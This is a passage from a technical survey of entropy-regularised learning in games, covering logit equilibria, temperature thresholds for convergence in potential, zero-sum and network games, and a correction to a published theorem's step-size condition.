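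Step one shows that Φ_τ never falls. Entropy is highest under uniform play, so if players start there, the expected potential never drops below its average over all combinations of actions. The matching game attains this minimum. In the Stag Hunt, players who start from uniform play move towards hunting hares at any temperature, because hunting hares gives a payoff 0.25 higher against a player who chooses at random. The hare equilibrium also has the higher potential, 1.5 against 1 for the stag, although both players would be better off hunting the stag. Maximising the potential makes sense only when it agrees with what the players or a designer want.

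One learning rule does find the maximum. In *log-linear learning*, which Lawrence Blume studied in 1993, one randomly chosen player at a time draws an action from its logit response to the others' latest actions. The players respond to actions and not to mixed strategies, so play keeps jumping between combinations of actions. In the long run it visits each combination a with probability

μ(a) = exp(Φ(a)/τ) / Z,

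where Z is the sum of these exponentials over all combinations. At low temperature almost all the probability lies on the combinations with the highest potential. In the Stag Hunt at τ = 0.2, the players spend about 92% of the time both hunting hares and 8% both hunting the stag.

Logit equilibria have a precise relation to this distribution. By the same calculation that turned a player's regularised payoff into a KL divergence,

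Φ_τ(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ μ).

So the highest logit equilibrium is the profile of independent strategies closest to μ, and the other logit equilibria are the other stationary points of the distance to μ. Each regularised update improves the approximation, but the process can get stuck at a poor one. Log-linear learning escapes because it is random, but this can take many rounds. If both players start on stag, it takes about 300 rounds for them to reach hare at τ = 0.2 and about 44,000 at τ = 0.1.

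Maddux and colleagues prove the first finite-time bound for log-linear learning in general potential games. The number of rounds needed to bring the expected potential within ε of its maximum grows polynomially in 1/ε but exponentially in the number of players. They point out that the exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions, since finding a combination of actions with nearly maximal potential is NP-complete. Cen and colleagues avoid exponential growth only because they count the rounds needed to reach any equilibrium, whatever its potential.

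In simulations by Hu and colleagues, the initial differences between agents vanished, but in games with several logit equilibria, those differences seemed to influence which equilibrium the population reached.

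## Any normal-form game with strong regularisation

In potential games, players can spend a long time near an unstable equilibrium, so the bound for those games does not give a linear rate. At a high enough temperature, any normal-form game has a single logit equilibrium and no unstable ones, and the regularised update converges to this equilibrium at a linear rate. But the equilibrium may be close to uniform play, so it matters how high the temperature has to be.

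### Why a high temperature helps

A *contraction* is a function from a set to itself that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor c < 1. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction on a set with no missing limit points has exactly one fixed point. Applying the function repeatedly converges to the fixed point from any starting point, and each application multiplies the distance to it by at most c.

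The logit response function maps each strategy profile to the profile of logit responses to it. When one player's strategy changes, the other players' payoff vectors change, and the logit formula divides those changes by τ in computing their responses. If τ is large enough, the responses to two different strategy profiles are closer together than the profiles themselves.

For example, in matching pennies, Garrido-Merchán computes the logit response of the player who wins when the coins match to an opponent who plays heads with probability 0.7. The player's expected payoff is 0.4 for heads and −0.4 for tails, so the player chooses heads with probability 0.69 at τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = 0.2. Against a fair coin, that probability is 0.5 at both temperatures. Raising the opponent's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore raises the player's by 0.19 at τ = 1 and by 0.48 at τ = 0.2.

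A contraction is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. Matching pennies, for example, still has a unique logit equilibrium at τ = 0.2, and learning with small steps converges to it.

### The theorem of Sun, Liu, Kumar and Shahrampour

The 2024 theorem of Sun and colleagues covers any normal-form game with payoffs between 0 and 1. Let K be the total number of actions, added up over all players. If τ > 2K and the learning rate is in a suitable range, then after k rounds of the regularised update

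QRE-gap ≤ 2τ × (1 − ητ + 2ηK)^k × D₀,

where D₀ is the largest difference, over all players and actions, between the logarithm of a starting probability and the logarithm of the logit response to the starting profile. If the players start from uniform play, D₀ is at most 1/τ, so the bound becomes 2 × (1 − ητ + 2ηK)^k.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the players' interests are related, and it concerns the last iterate.

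### The proof

The proof uses the auxiliary sequence ξ from the potential-game theorem, which follows the regularised update without rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. As before, let d be the largest entry of |log ξ − r/τ| over all players and actions. The recursion is also the same:

new log ξ − new r/τ = (1 − ητ)(log ξ − r/τ) + (r − new r)/τ.

In potential games, the rising potential limited how much the payoffs could move over the whole run. A general normal-form game need not have a potential, so Sun and colleagues bound how much the payoffs move in each round by the current error d. Below, the "total change" in a set of probabilities is the sum of their absolute changes.

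1. No payoff in a player's payoff vector changes by more than the total change in the probabilities of the other players' joint actions, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1.
2. That total change is at most the sum, over the players, of the total change in each player's own strategy. To see this, switch the players to their new strategies one at a time.
3. For a player with m actions, the total change is at most m times the largest change in any one probability.
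4. A probability changes by no more than its logarithm does, because probabilities are at most 1.
5. The logarithm of a probability changes by at most twice the largest change in log ξ. Rescaling can add as much again as the change in log ξ itself.
6. By the rule for ξ, log ξ changes by exactly −ητ(log ξ − r/τ), which is at most ητd in size.

Multiplying these together and adding over the players, no payoff changes by more than 2Kητd in a round. The recursion then gives

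new d ≤ (1 − ητ)d + 2ηKd = (1 − ητ + 2ηK)d.

If τ > 2K, the factor is below 1, so the error shrinks in every round. The QRE-gap is at most 2τd, as in the potential-game proof. Sun and colleagues scale the first ξ so that d starts at D₀, which completes the proof.

### A missing condition on the learning rate

The theorem allows any learning rate η between 0 and 1/(τ − 2K). This range keeps the factor 1 − ητ + 2ηK positive, but it doesn't ensure that ητ ≤ 1. The proof needs ητ ≤ 1 because the recursion multiplies the old error by 1 − ητ, whose absolute value is ητ − 1 when ητ exceeds 1.

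The theorem is false without a tighter limit on the step size η. Suppose two players have two actions each and every payoff is zero, so the logit response is uniform play. Here K = 4, and at τ = 9 the theorem allows any η below 1. At η = 0.9 its error bound falls tenfold each round. But the update multiplies each player's log-odds by 1 − ητ = −7.1, so a player who starts with probability 0.6 on the first action moves to 0.05 and then to almost exactly 1.

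The published letter in *IEEE Control Systems Letters* gives the same range for η as the preprint, except that it also states that η is positive. Both versions mention 0 < ητ < 1 earlier, when they describe play against fixed opponents. Adding η ≤ 1/τ to the theorem repairs it. The proof also works for every positive η below 2/(τ + 2K), because the factor |1 − ητ| + 2ηK is then below 1. This factor is smallest at η = 1/τ, where it equals 2K/τ and each player plays its logit response to the previous round.

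### A threshold that doesn't depend on the number of actions

The condition τ > 2K becomes stricter with every action added to the game because steps 3 to 5 of the proof treat each action separately. The softmax formula gives a much better bound.

Suppose log ξ(a) changes at the rate δ(a). Then π(a) changes at the rate π(a) × (δ(a) − average of δ under π). The absolute values of these rates sum to the average distance of δ(a) from its mean under π. This is at most the standard deviation of δ(a), which is at most the largest |δ(a)|. So the sum of the absolute changes in a player's probabilities is at most the largest change in log ξ, regardless of the number of actions. The logit response therefore changes by at most 1/τ in total probability per unit change in payoffs.

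Step 1 loses another factor of two, because when probabilities change, the total increase equals the total decrease, so the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 changes by at most half the total absolute change. Finally, a player's expected payoff from each action depends only on the strategies of the other N − 1 players.

With these changes, no payoff moves by more than ητd × (N − 1)/2 in a round, and the recursion becomes

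new d ≤ (1 − η(τ − (N − 1)/2)) × d, for η ≤ 1/τ.

The regularised update therefore converges at a linear rate in every game with payoffs between 0 and 1 if

τ > (N − 1)/2.

The QRE-gap is at most τd²/2, by the sharper bound in the potential-game section, so the bound on the gap falls by the square of this factor each round. With three players, τ = 2 and η = 1/2, the factor is 1/2 and the bound falls fourfold each round.

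For two players the threshold is 1/2, and no lower threshold guarantees a unique equilibrium in every two-player game. The matching game, with payoffs of 0 and 1, gains two more equilibria as soon as τ falls below 1/2.

### What the two thresholds allow players to do

Two payoffs differ by at most 1, so the ratio of a player's two action probabilities is at most exp(1/τ). At τ = 8, the smallest value that Sun and colleagues' condition allows for a 2×2 game, this bound is 1.13, and the most uneven split is 53:47. At τ = 1/2 the ratio can reach 7.4, a split of 88:12.

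The players also have little to learn at the higher temperature. Hoeffding's lemma shows that uniform play has a QRE-gap of at most 1/(8τ) in any game with payoffs between 0 and 1. At τ = 8 this bound is 1/64, less than 2% of the payoff range, before the first update. The difference between the thresholds grows with the number of actions. For two players with a hundred actions each, Sun and colleagues' condition requires τ > 400, at which temperatures no action is more than 0.25% likelier than another.

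Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their condition prevents the logit equilibrium from approximating a Nash equilibrium. The entropy bound on the Nash gap is τ log m. For a 2×2 game at τ = 8 this is 5.5, although no player can gain more than 1 by deviating. At τ = 1/2 the bound for the same game is 0.35, and it stays below 1 for up to seven actions per player, so it is loose but still informative.

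### More than two players

With three or more players, (N − 1)/2 is higher than necessary. Measuring distance in another way gives a better threshold.

Consider a small change in which the logarithm of player j's probability of action b changes at the rate v_j(b). Since the probabilities must add up to one, v_j averages to zero under player j's strategy. Let V_j be the variance of v_j(b) when player j draws b from its strategy, and let V be the sum of V_j over all players. V measures the size of the change using the Fisher information matrix, as the natural policy gradient does.

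Player i's expected payoff for action a, averaged over the others' random actions, changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the payoff and the sum of the others' v_j. The payoff lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 1/2. The players randomise independently, so the sum has variance V − V_i. The covariance is therefore at most half the square root of V − V_i.

The logarithms of player i's logit response change at these rates divided by τ, apart from a common constant. Their variance is at most (V − V_i)/(4τ²), and adding over the players gives (N − 1)V/(4τ²). So the logit response shrinks every small change by a factor of at least √(N − 1)/(2τ). The distance between two profiles is the length of the shortest path between them, so the same factor applies to large distances. The logit response is a contraction in any game with payoffs between 0 and 1 if

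τ > √(N − 1)/2.

For two players this is again 1/2. For 101 players it is 5, whereas the total-probability argument gives 50. The proof covers the case η = 1/τ, in which players move all the way to their logit responses in each round. For smaller learning rates, the proof uses the eigenvalue test and shows only that play starting near the unique equilibrium converges to it.

The threshold has to grow with the number of players at about this rate. Suppose each player chooses between two actions and gets 1 for agreeing with the majority of the others, 1/2 if the others are tied and 0 otherwise. With four players, uniform play is unstable and two more equilibria exist when τ is below 0.75, while the sufficient value is √3/2 ≈ 0.87. With 101 players, this happens when τ is below about 4.

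### Earlier conditions

Conditions that don't depend on the number of actions are older than Sun and colleagues' theorem. Cominetti, Melo and Sorin (2010), in *A payoff-based learning procedure and its application to traffic games*, studied players who observe only their own payoffs. They describe the game by its influence θ, the most that any one player can change another player's payoff for an action by switching alone. If all players have the same temperature and

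τ > 2(N − 1)θ,

the map from players' payoff estimates to the payoffs that result is a contraction, and their learning process converges with probability one. The condition also has a version for players with different temperatures.

Their proof has the same two steps, from strategies to payoffs and from payoffs to strategies, but the constant in each step is twice as large as necessary. With the sharper constants derived above, the argument works for τ > (N − 1)θ/2. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, θ is at most 1, so τ > (N − 1)/2 is again enough.

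Cominetti and colleagues also consider drivers who choose between parallel routes. They prove convergence for τ > (N − 1)θ/2, where θ is the largest delay that one additional driver causes. But if all drivers have the same temperature, the equilibrium is already unique for τ > θ/2, for any number of drivers. In the earlier example with ten commuters and θ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.45 for convergence and 0.05 for uniqueness.

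Between these temperatures, the game has only one equilibrium, but the commuters overshoot it unless they take small steps. Cominetti and colleagues prove that this equilibrium attracts nearby play in continuous time throughout this range. Their simulations suggest that it attracts play from any starting point.

### Monotonicity

The cancellation identity from the zero-sum section leads to another proof, which distinguishes between feedback that reinforces a change and feedback that opposes it. For two profiles of a general game, the sum in that identity equals

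payoff part − τ × (symmetrised KL divergence).

In zero-sum games the payoff part is zero. In other games, by the bounds above, it is at most (N − 1)θ/2 times the sum of the squared total changes in the players' strategies. By Pinsker's inequality, the symmetrised KL divergence is at least that sum. The whole expression is therefore negative for any two different profiles if τ > (N − 1)θ/2. The equilibrium is then unique, and under the smooth Q-learning flow the KL divergence D from equilibrium satisfies

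D(t) ≤ exp(−(τ − (N − 1)θ/2) × t) × D(0).

Emerson Melo also used the theory of variational inequalities to study uniqueness in *On the uniqueness of quantal response equilibria* (2022). *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) combines a uniqueness theorem of this kind with a proof that the flow converges. The theorem assumes τ > (N − 1)θ, a threshold twice the value above, and gives no convergence rate.

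Hussain and colleagues also give a condition under which players whose play never settles earn a higher total payoff than they would at the equilibrium. In some of their simulated games, more exploration led to convergence but lowered payoffs.

The table lists the temperature above which each condition guarantees convergence, for payoffs between 0 and 1 and θ = 1.

| Condition | 2 players, 2 actions each | 3 players with 3, 4 and 5 actions | 5 players, 10 actions each | What converges |
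|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: 2K | 8 | 24 | 100 | Regularised update, linear rate |
| Cominetti and colleagues: 2(N − 1) | 2 | 4 | 8 | Learning from own payoffs, in the limit |
| Hussain and colleagues, 2023: N − 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Smooth Q-learning flow, in the limit |
| Total-probability argument: (N − 1)/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Regularised update, linear rate |
| Variance argument: √(N − 1)/2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | Repeated logit response, linear rate |

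### Networks

In many large games each player interacts directly with only a few others. The total-probability argument adds up the influence of each other player separately, so it requires only that τ exceed half the total influence on any one player. Players who have no influence add nothing to this total.

*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) proves several conditions of this kind for the smooth Q-learning flow on polymatrix games. One sufficient condition is that each player's temperature exceeds its number of neighbours times the largest influence of any one neighbour. This condition doesn't depend directly on the total number of players.

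Their other conditions use monotonicity. For a pair of neighbours with payoff matrices A and B, each with its own player's actions as rows, the *intensity of identical interests* is the largest singular value of A + Bᵀ. It is zero if the pair plays a zero-sum game and large if the two players want the same outcomes. Let σ be its highest value over the network. The flow converges if every temperature exceeds σ/2 times the largest number of neighbours any player has. If every pair plays the same game, the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix can replace the largest number of neighbours.

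Using this eigenvalue instead of the number of neighbours allows a much smaller τ when one player has many neighbours. Suppose a central player plays the matching game with each of 100 others, who don't interact with each other. Then σ = 2, and the condition is τ > 100 with the number of neighbours but τ > 10 with the eigenvalue. In a ring, both conditions are τ > 2.

Wang proves that entropy has a curvature of at least 2, rather than the usual estimate of 1, in every direction in which the probabilities still sum to one. This improves the bound by a further factor of two. For matching games on a network, Wang's theorem gives a unique equilibrium above τ = 5 with the central player and above τ = 1 in the ring. These thresholds are exact, because uniform play becomes unstable below them.

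Wang's contraction theorem also lets players bound their distance from the equilibrium. If the logit response shrinks distances by a factor q, the distance from the current profile to the equilibrium is at most the length of the next step divided by 1 − q. At q = 0.9, players whose strategies would change by 0.001 in the next round are within 0.01 of the equilibrium. A small QRE-gap alone doesn't guarantee that the profile is close to the equilibrium.

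Wang uses Euclidean distance, which works better than total probability when influences have mixed signs and partly cancel. In one of Wang's examples with m interacting blocks, the logit response is a contraction, but the test based on total influence fails by a factor of order √m. Total probability can work better when there are many actions. For example, in a two-player game with payoffs of 0 and 1, the relevant singular value of the payoff matrix can grow as the square root of the number of actions, while half the total influence stays at 1/2.

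The same number appears in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026). Each agent in that paper adjusts a probability distribution over responses, such as a language model's answers to a prompt. It favours responses that its own annotators would often prefer to one drawn from the distributions of the agents it observes. Its objective also includes a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference distribution, which is equivalent to the entropy term if the reference is uniform.

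Winning probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the weights that an agent gives to the agents it observes add up to one, so half the total influence is at most 1/2. Vojnović proves that, for any number of agents, play converges to a unique equilibrium at a linear rate if every temperature exceeds 1/2. More generally, this holds if the matrix of weights, with each row divided by that agent's temperature, has a spectral radius below 2. For two agents who observe only each other, this means that the product of their temperatures must exceed 1/4. For example, one can have a temperature of 0.1 if the other's is above 2.5.

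### The experiments

Sun and colleagues tested the regularised update on a three-player game with independent random payoffs, in which the players have 3, 4 and 5 actions. Their theorem requires τ > 24 for this game. With little or no regularisation, play did not converge. At τ of about 0.1 it converged at a linear rate, and it converged faster at higher temperatures.

The preprint states the learning rate as 1/(2(τ − 2K)). At τ = 0.1 and K = 12 this is about −0.021, and a negative learning rate would move players towards worse actions. The published letter replaces the minus sign with a plus sign, which gives 0.021. The theorem doesn't cover any learning rate at τ = 0.1, although both versions describe the formula as within its range. With the plus sign, ητ is 0.002, so each round moves the log-probabilities only 0.2% of the way to the logit response.

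Sun and colleagues suggest that games with random payoffs may be easier than the worst case their theorem must cover. The eigenvalue test supports this, because each player's influence on another is averaged over the third player's actions, and random payoffs partly cancel in the average. If the payoffs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a standard random-matrix estimate puts the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian J near uniform play at about 0.09/τ in absolute value. At τ = 0.1 that is 0.9, just below the value of 1 at which instability becomes possible. The estimate is rough for such a small game, and the experiment shows only one game, so neither is much evidence about games with strong common interests. For example, a three-player game in which two players play the matching game and the third has no influence has a unique equilibrium only if τ ≥ 1/2.

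In another experiment, five players with ten actions each formed a ring, and each pair of neighbours played a random zero-sum game. The theorem requires τ > 100 for this game, but play again converged at much lower temperatures. The Nash gap was small with moderate regularisation and larger with strong regularisation. On zero-sum networks, however, the plain update converges at any positive temperature if the steps are small, so convergence on the ring is not evidence that low temperatures suffice in general.

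Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in a Markov game with three players, five states and five actions per player. Their theorem doesn't cover this game, and they leave the theory of such games to future work.

### Games with many stages

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, study games with private information and discount factor γ, which they use to coordinate teams of language models. They prove that, when payoffs per step are at most 1, repeated logit responses converge at a linear rate if the lowest temperature exceeds NC/2. The constant C measures how strongly one player's strategy affects another's long-run payoffs, and is at most (2 − γ)/(1 − γ)².

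This guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows. With three players and γ = 0.9, the upper limit on C gives a threshold of 165, although a player's total discounted payoff is at most 10. Xie and colleagues call the condition conservative and prefer a monotonicity condition.

Under that condition, the equilibrium is unique if the lowest temperature exceeds a coupling constant L, which bounds the payoff part of the identity above relative to the squared total changes in strategies. Xie and colleagues describe a game with L = 0 as fully cooperative, but by their definition L is also zero in two-player zero-sum games. In the matching game L is 1/2, so the condition gives the exact threshold. To prove a linear rate, they also assume that the payoff gradients change smoothly and that every probability stays above a fixed positive level during learning. Sun and colleagues don't need this lower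 limit, because they track the logarithms of the probabilities.

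## Lowering the temperature towards Nash equilibrium

High temperatures make learning converge, but the equilibrium it reaches may be far from any Nash equilibrium. Because Nash gap ≤ QRE-gap + τ log m, the players can ensure that none of them can gain more than ε by deviating in the original game if they set τ = ε/(2 log m) and learn until the QRE-gap is at most ε/2. With a hundred actions each and ε = 0.01, τ is about 0.0011.

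For an exact logit equilibrium, Hussain and colleagues replace the bound with an equation. The most that a player can gain by deviating is

τ × (log of its largest probability + entropy of its strategy).

This is zero if the player mixes uniformly, so a uniform logit equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. It is close to zero if one action has almost all the probability, and largest in between. The bracket is at most 0.28 with two actions (log 2 = 0.69) and at most 2.6 with a hundred actions (log 100 = 4.6). So log m overestimates the maximum by a modest factor, and τ must still shrink in proportion to ε in the worst case.

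### What a small fixed temperature costs

In two-player zero-sum games, Cen and colleagues (2021) measure the error by the duality gap and set

τ = (ε/4) / (log m + log n),

where m and n are the two numbers of actions. At this temperature the entropy terms change the payoff of any profile by at most ε/4, and the duality gap by at most ε/2. The players then only need to bring the regularised duality gap below ε/2. The bound on that gap shrinks by a factor 1 − ητ per iteration, and OMWU may keep η = 1/(4M) however low the temperature is, where M is the largest absolute payoff. The number of iterations is therefore of order M/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

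With a hundred actions per player and M = 1, the theorem's constants give about 242,000 iterations for ε = 0.01 and 3.1 million for ε = 0.001. The iteration count no longer grows linearly in log(1/ε), because the convergence rate depends on τ, which depends on ε.

The table compares this with other rules for zero-sum games, leaving out logarithmic factors and the payoff scale. The fourth row follows because the step-size limit for the plain update is proportional to τ, so each iteration reduces the error by a fraction of order τ².

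| Rule | What converges | Iterations for an ε-Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, τ = 0 | Average iterate | 1/ε² |
| OMWU, τ = 0 | Average iterate | 1/ε |
| OMWU, τ = 0, unique Nash equilibrium | Last iterate | Linear rate in the end, with constants that depend on the game |
| Plain regularised update, τ of order ε | Last iterate | 1/ε² |
| Predictive update or OMWU, τ of order ε | Last iterate | 1/ε |

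Adding entropy doesn't improve on the best rate for averages, but it makes the strategies in use converge, with explicit constants, even if the game has many Nash equilibria. The constants in the third row are a real weakness. Yang Cai and colleagues showed in 2024 that in some 2 × 2 games the last iterate of OMWU without entropy can keep a large duality gap for arbitrarily long, because old payoffs influence the rule for too long. Linear programming finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time if the whole payoff matrix is available, so these rules are useful mainly when no one has the matrix or it is too large to store.

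For discounted zero-sum Markov games, Cen and colleagues obtain an iteration count of order 1/((1 − γ)³ε), again up to logarithmic factors. They also show that a player using OMWU against any opponent, with learning rate 1/((t + 1)τ) at step t, has *regret* of order (log T)/τ in the regularised game over a horizon of T steps. Regret is the player's total loss compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In the original game, the entropy adds a term of order τT. Choosing τ of order √(log T/T) balances the two terms and gives a regret of order √(T log T), which is nearly the usual rate for such guarantees.

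Potential games are more expensive. Substituting τ = ε/(2 log m) into the bound for the average QRE-gap, Cen and colleagues (2022) need a number of iterations of order

min(√N, Φmax) × Φmax / ε⁴

to bring the average Nash gap below ε. Gradient ascent directly on the probabilities, and natural policy gradient with a logarithmic penalty on small probabilities, have bounds of order N × m × Φmax / ε². So entropy wins only if there are many players or actions. In an identical-interest game with four players and 20 actions each, the two formulas are nearly equal at ε = 0.1, with 10,000 against 8,000. At ε = 0.01 they give 100 million against 800,000. These are orders of magnitude without constants, and the true constant for the entropy method is large. At ε = 0.1 its theorem asks for about 46 million iterations in this game.

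### Lowering the temperature in stages

A small τ slows learning in the early iterations, when the players are still far from any equilibrium and could use a larger τ. They can instead start with a large τ, then halve it and continue from the strategies they have reached. Cen and colleagues (2021) suggest such a schedule for practice but don't analyse it.

The zero-sum structure makes it possible to say how far the target moves between stages. Let π be the logit equilibrium at τ, let π′ be the one at a lower temperature τ′, and let H be the sum of both players' entropies. Each equilibrium condition expresses payoffs as τ times log-probabilities. Writing down both conditions, multiplying each by the difference in strategies and adding makes the payoffs cancel, which leaves

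τ KL(π′ ‖ π) + τ′ KL(π ‖ π′) = (τ − τ′) × (H(π) − H(π′)).

Total entropy therefore never rises as the temperature falls. If τ′ = τ/2, the distance KL(π′ ‖ π) is at most half the drop in entropy. The drops over all stages add up to at most log m + log n, so the distances between successive targets add up to at most (log m + log n)/2, however many stages there are.

Each stage thus starts reasonably close to its target, but this saves few iterations because the count depends on the starting distance only through its logarithm. With OMWU, a stage at temperature τ takes about 1/(ητ) iterations times a logarithm. Halving τ doubles this number, so all the earlier stages together take about as many iterations as the last. The worst-case total is still of order 1/ε. Staging does give a usable approximation at the end of every stage, so the players needn't choose ε in advance.

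Outside zero-sum games there may be several equilibria, or none that attracts the players at low temperature. Hussain and colleagues, in their work on networks, propose a schedule for lowering the temperatures in this case. A coordinator starts with temperatures high enough to guarantee convergence and lets the players learn. The coordinator then uses the exact formula to find the player who could gain most by deviating, and lowers only that player's temperature. After each change the coordinator checks the last few hundred iterations. If any probability still fluctuates by more than a small relative tolerance, the procedure stops and returns the last equilibrium it found.

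They tested this schedule on 500 random games in which 15 players with two actions each formed a ring. The most that any player could gain by changing strategy alone fell during learning, and so did the sum of the players' gains. In a separate game with five players, both measures kept falling until the convergence check failed after about 80,000 iterations. The final error therefore depends on the game, so this kind of schedule can't guarantee an ε chosen in advance.

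### Moving the reference strategy

Sokota and colleagues' magnetic mirror descent can pull players towards any *reference strategy* ρ, the magnet, and not only towards uniform play. With KL penalties the update is

new π(a) ∝ π(a)^(1−ητ) × ρ(a)^(ητ) × exp(η r(a)).

With the reference policy ρ fixed, play in a zero-sum game converges to the profile in which every player plays π(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp(r(a)/τ). The players can then use that profile as their new reference and repeat the process without lowering τ.

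To see why this approaches a Nash equilibrium, let ρ′ be the equilibrium with reference ρ. The same algebra as before shows that, for any profile π in a two-player zero-sum game,

KL(π ‖ ρ′) = KL(π ‖ ρ) − KL(ρ′ ‖ ρ) − G/τ,

where G is the sum of what the two players would earn if each switched alone from ρ′ to its part of π. When π is a Nash equilibrium, G can't be negative, because a Nash strategy guarantees its player the value of the game. So every move of the reference brings it closer to every Nash equilibrium at once.

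Adding up the equation over K moves from a uniform start also gives a rate. The average of the references has a duality gap of at most

τ (log m + log n) / K.

Making K moves at temperature τ improves this bound as much as dividing the temperature by K. Each move takes about 1/(ητ) iterations, up to logarithmic factors, so τ cancels from the total, which is again of order 1/ε.

The last reference can do much better than the average. The table uses the game from the zero-sum worked example, in which the first player's payoffs have rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1) and both players choose their first action with probability 0.4 at the Nash equilibrium. It keeps τ at 1, which is a high temperature for this game, and assumes the players solve each stage exactly.

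| Stage | First player's probability | Second player's probability | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform reference) | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.407 | 0.04 |

With a fixed uniform reference, the gap would stay at 0.17. With a moving reference, the distance to equilibrium is multiplied by about 0.64 at each stage, which is τ/√(τ² + ‖B‖²) for this game's interaction strength of ‖B‖ = 1.2. Moving references can therefore converge to an exact Nash equilibrium at a linear rate if the equilibrium uses every action. But the factor depends on the game, and no bound of this kind covers all zero-sum games.

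Mutation offers another kind of pull. Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, start from a model in evolutionary biology in which a small part of the population switches type at random. *Follow the regularised leader* is the general family to which multiplicative weights belongs. Their player adds the term

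μ (c(a) − π(a)) / π(a)

to the payoff of each action, where c is the reference strategy and μ the mutation rate. An action that the player uses less often than c gets a bonus, and the bonus becomes very large as the probability goes to zero.

The resting points are not logit equilibria. Setting the change in each probability to zero gives

π(a) = μ c(a) / (μ + v − r(a)),

where v is the player's average payoff. Probability falls in inverse proportion to the payoff shortfall, where a logit response has an exponential. Since π(a) is positive, r(a) is always below v + μ, so no player can gain more than μ by deviating. The number of actions doesn't enter, unlike in the bound τ log m.

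In continuous time and with a fixed reference, Abe and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the resting point decays at least as fast as exp(−μξt), where ξ is the smallest ratio c(a)/π(a) at the resting point. With a uniform reference, ξ can be as small as 1/m if the resting point concentrates on one action. For a hundred actions per player and a total error of ε, the guaranteed rate is then ε/200, compared with ε/9.2 for the entropy flow. If the resting point is nearly uniform, the mutation flow has the better guaranteed rate, about ε/2.

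To find an exact Nash equilibrium, Abe and colleagues replace the reference strategy with the current one every N rounds, an idea from Julien Perolat and colleagues. Their convergence theorem doesn't cover this discrete version. In their simulations, the method converged faster than ordinary and optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader when players saw their full payoff vectors.

### Shapley's game

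These methods rely on the cancellation of payoffs in zero-sum games. A 3 × 3 game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 shows what can happen without it. Both players choose from the same three actions, arranged in a cycle. The first player gets 1 if the actions match, and the second gets 1 if its action comes right after the first player's in the cycle. All other payoffs are 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random, and this is also a logit equilibrium at every temperature.

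The eigenvalue test shows when learners reach it. At uniform play a small shift in one player's probabilities changes the other player's logit response by 1/(3τ) times as much, with the actions moved one place around the cycle if the second player is the one responding. Going once around both players multiplies a displacement by 1/(9τ²) and rotates it by a third of a turn. The eigenvalues of J are the square roots of this product:

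(1/(3τ)) × e^(±iπ/3) and (1/(3τ)) × e^(±2iπ/3).

The first pair has real part 1/(6τ). When τ is below 1/6, this exceeds 1 and uniform play is not attracting at any step size. When τ is above 1/6, uniform play is attracting if the step size is small enough, as the table shows. As before, s = ητ, and at s = 1 the players move directly to their logit responses.

| τ | Steps s for which uniform play attracts nearby players |
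|---|---|
| 0.5 | up to 1 |
| 1/3 | below 1 |
| 0.25 | below 0.46 |
| 0.2 | below 0.16 |
| 0.17 | below 0.014 |
| 1/6 or less | none |

The general guarantees require temperatures well above this boundary. The total-probability argument requires τ > 1/2, three times as high, and the condition of Sun and colleagues requires τ > 12, 72 times as high. This comparison slightly overstates how loose the guarantees are, because they hold from any starting point and the eigenvalue test does not.

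Prediction helps a little. By the same test, players using the predictive update can still converge at τ = 0.15 if s is about 0.15, but at τ = 0.14 they can't converge at any step size. So, unlike in zero-sum games, the instability isn't caused only by responding to outdated payoffs.

Moving the reference does not guarantee convergence to the Nash equilibrium either. Replacing the reference with the new equilibrium multiplies a small displacement from the Nash equilibrium by 1/(1 − μ), where μ is an eigenvalue of J. In Shapley's game this shrinks all displacements only if τ is below 1/3. At τ = 1/2, the players are sure to find the logit equilibrium of each stage, but the successive equilibria spiral away from the Nash equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by 13% per move. Between 1/6 and 1/3, the learning within each stage and the updating of the reference both converge locally,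 so players who start near the Nash equilibrium reach it. No temperature achieves this if an eigenvalue is real and positive. In the matching game that is harmless, because the references leave uniform play for one of the pure equilibria. Shapley's game has no other equilibrium for them to reach.

Hussain and colleagues simulated a network version of the game with 15 players. At low temperatures the players' probabilities kept varying over most of the range from 0 to 1, and above a threshold temperature they settled. This threshold grew linearly with the number of players when everyone interacted with everyone else, but didn't depend on it when the players formed a ring. It was much lower in a nearly zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors.

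Shapley's game is trivial to solve centrally, because a program that traces the principal branch starts at uniform play and stays there. The difficulty is in learning the equilibrium, and at low temperatures it arises for every equilibrium that uses all the actions, unless the eigenvalues there are purely imaginary.

### Temperature as a limit to learning

*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2025) uses this instability to predict how people play. In its account, players estimate payoffs more precisely as they gain experience, but only while the others' behaviour is stationary. Precision, β = 1/τ, therefore rises slowly from zero. After each small increase, the players start from the previous equilibrium and repeatedly jump to their logit responses. β keeps rising until play fails to settle. That point is the barrier to learning, and the last stable equilibrium is the prediction for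 that game.

Compte proves that the process stays on the principal branch at least until the branch turns back or an eigenvalue of J reaches absolute value 1. If the game has a single logit equilibrium at every precision, the barrier is essentially where the eigenvalue crosses 1 in absolute value. Doubling all payoffs doesn't change the prediction, whereas the results at a fixed τ would change.

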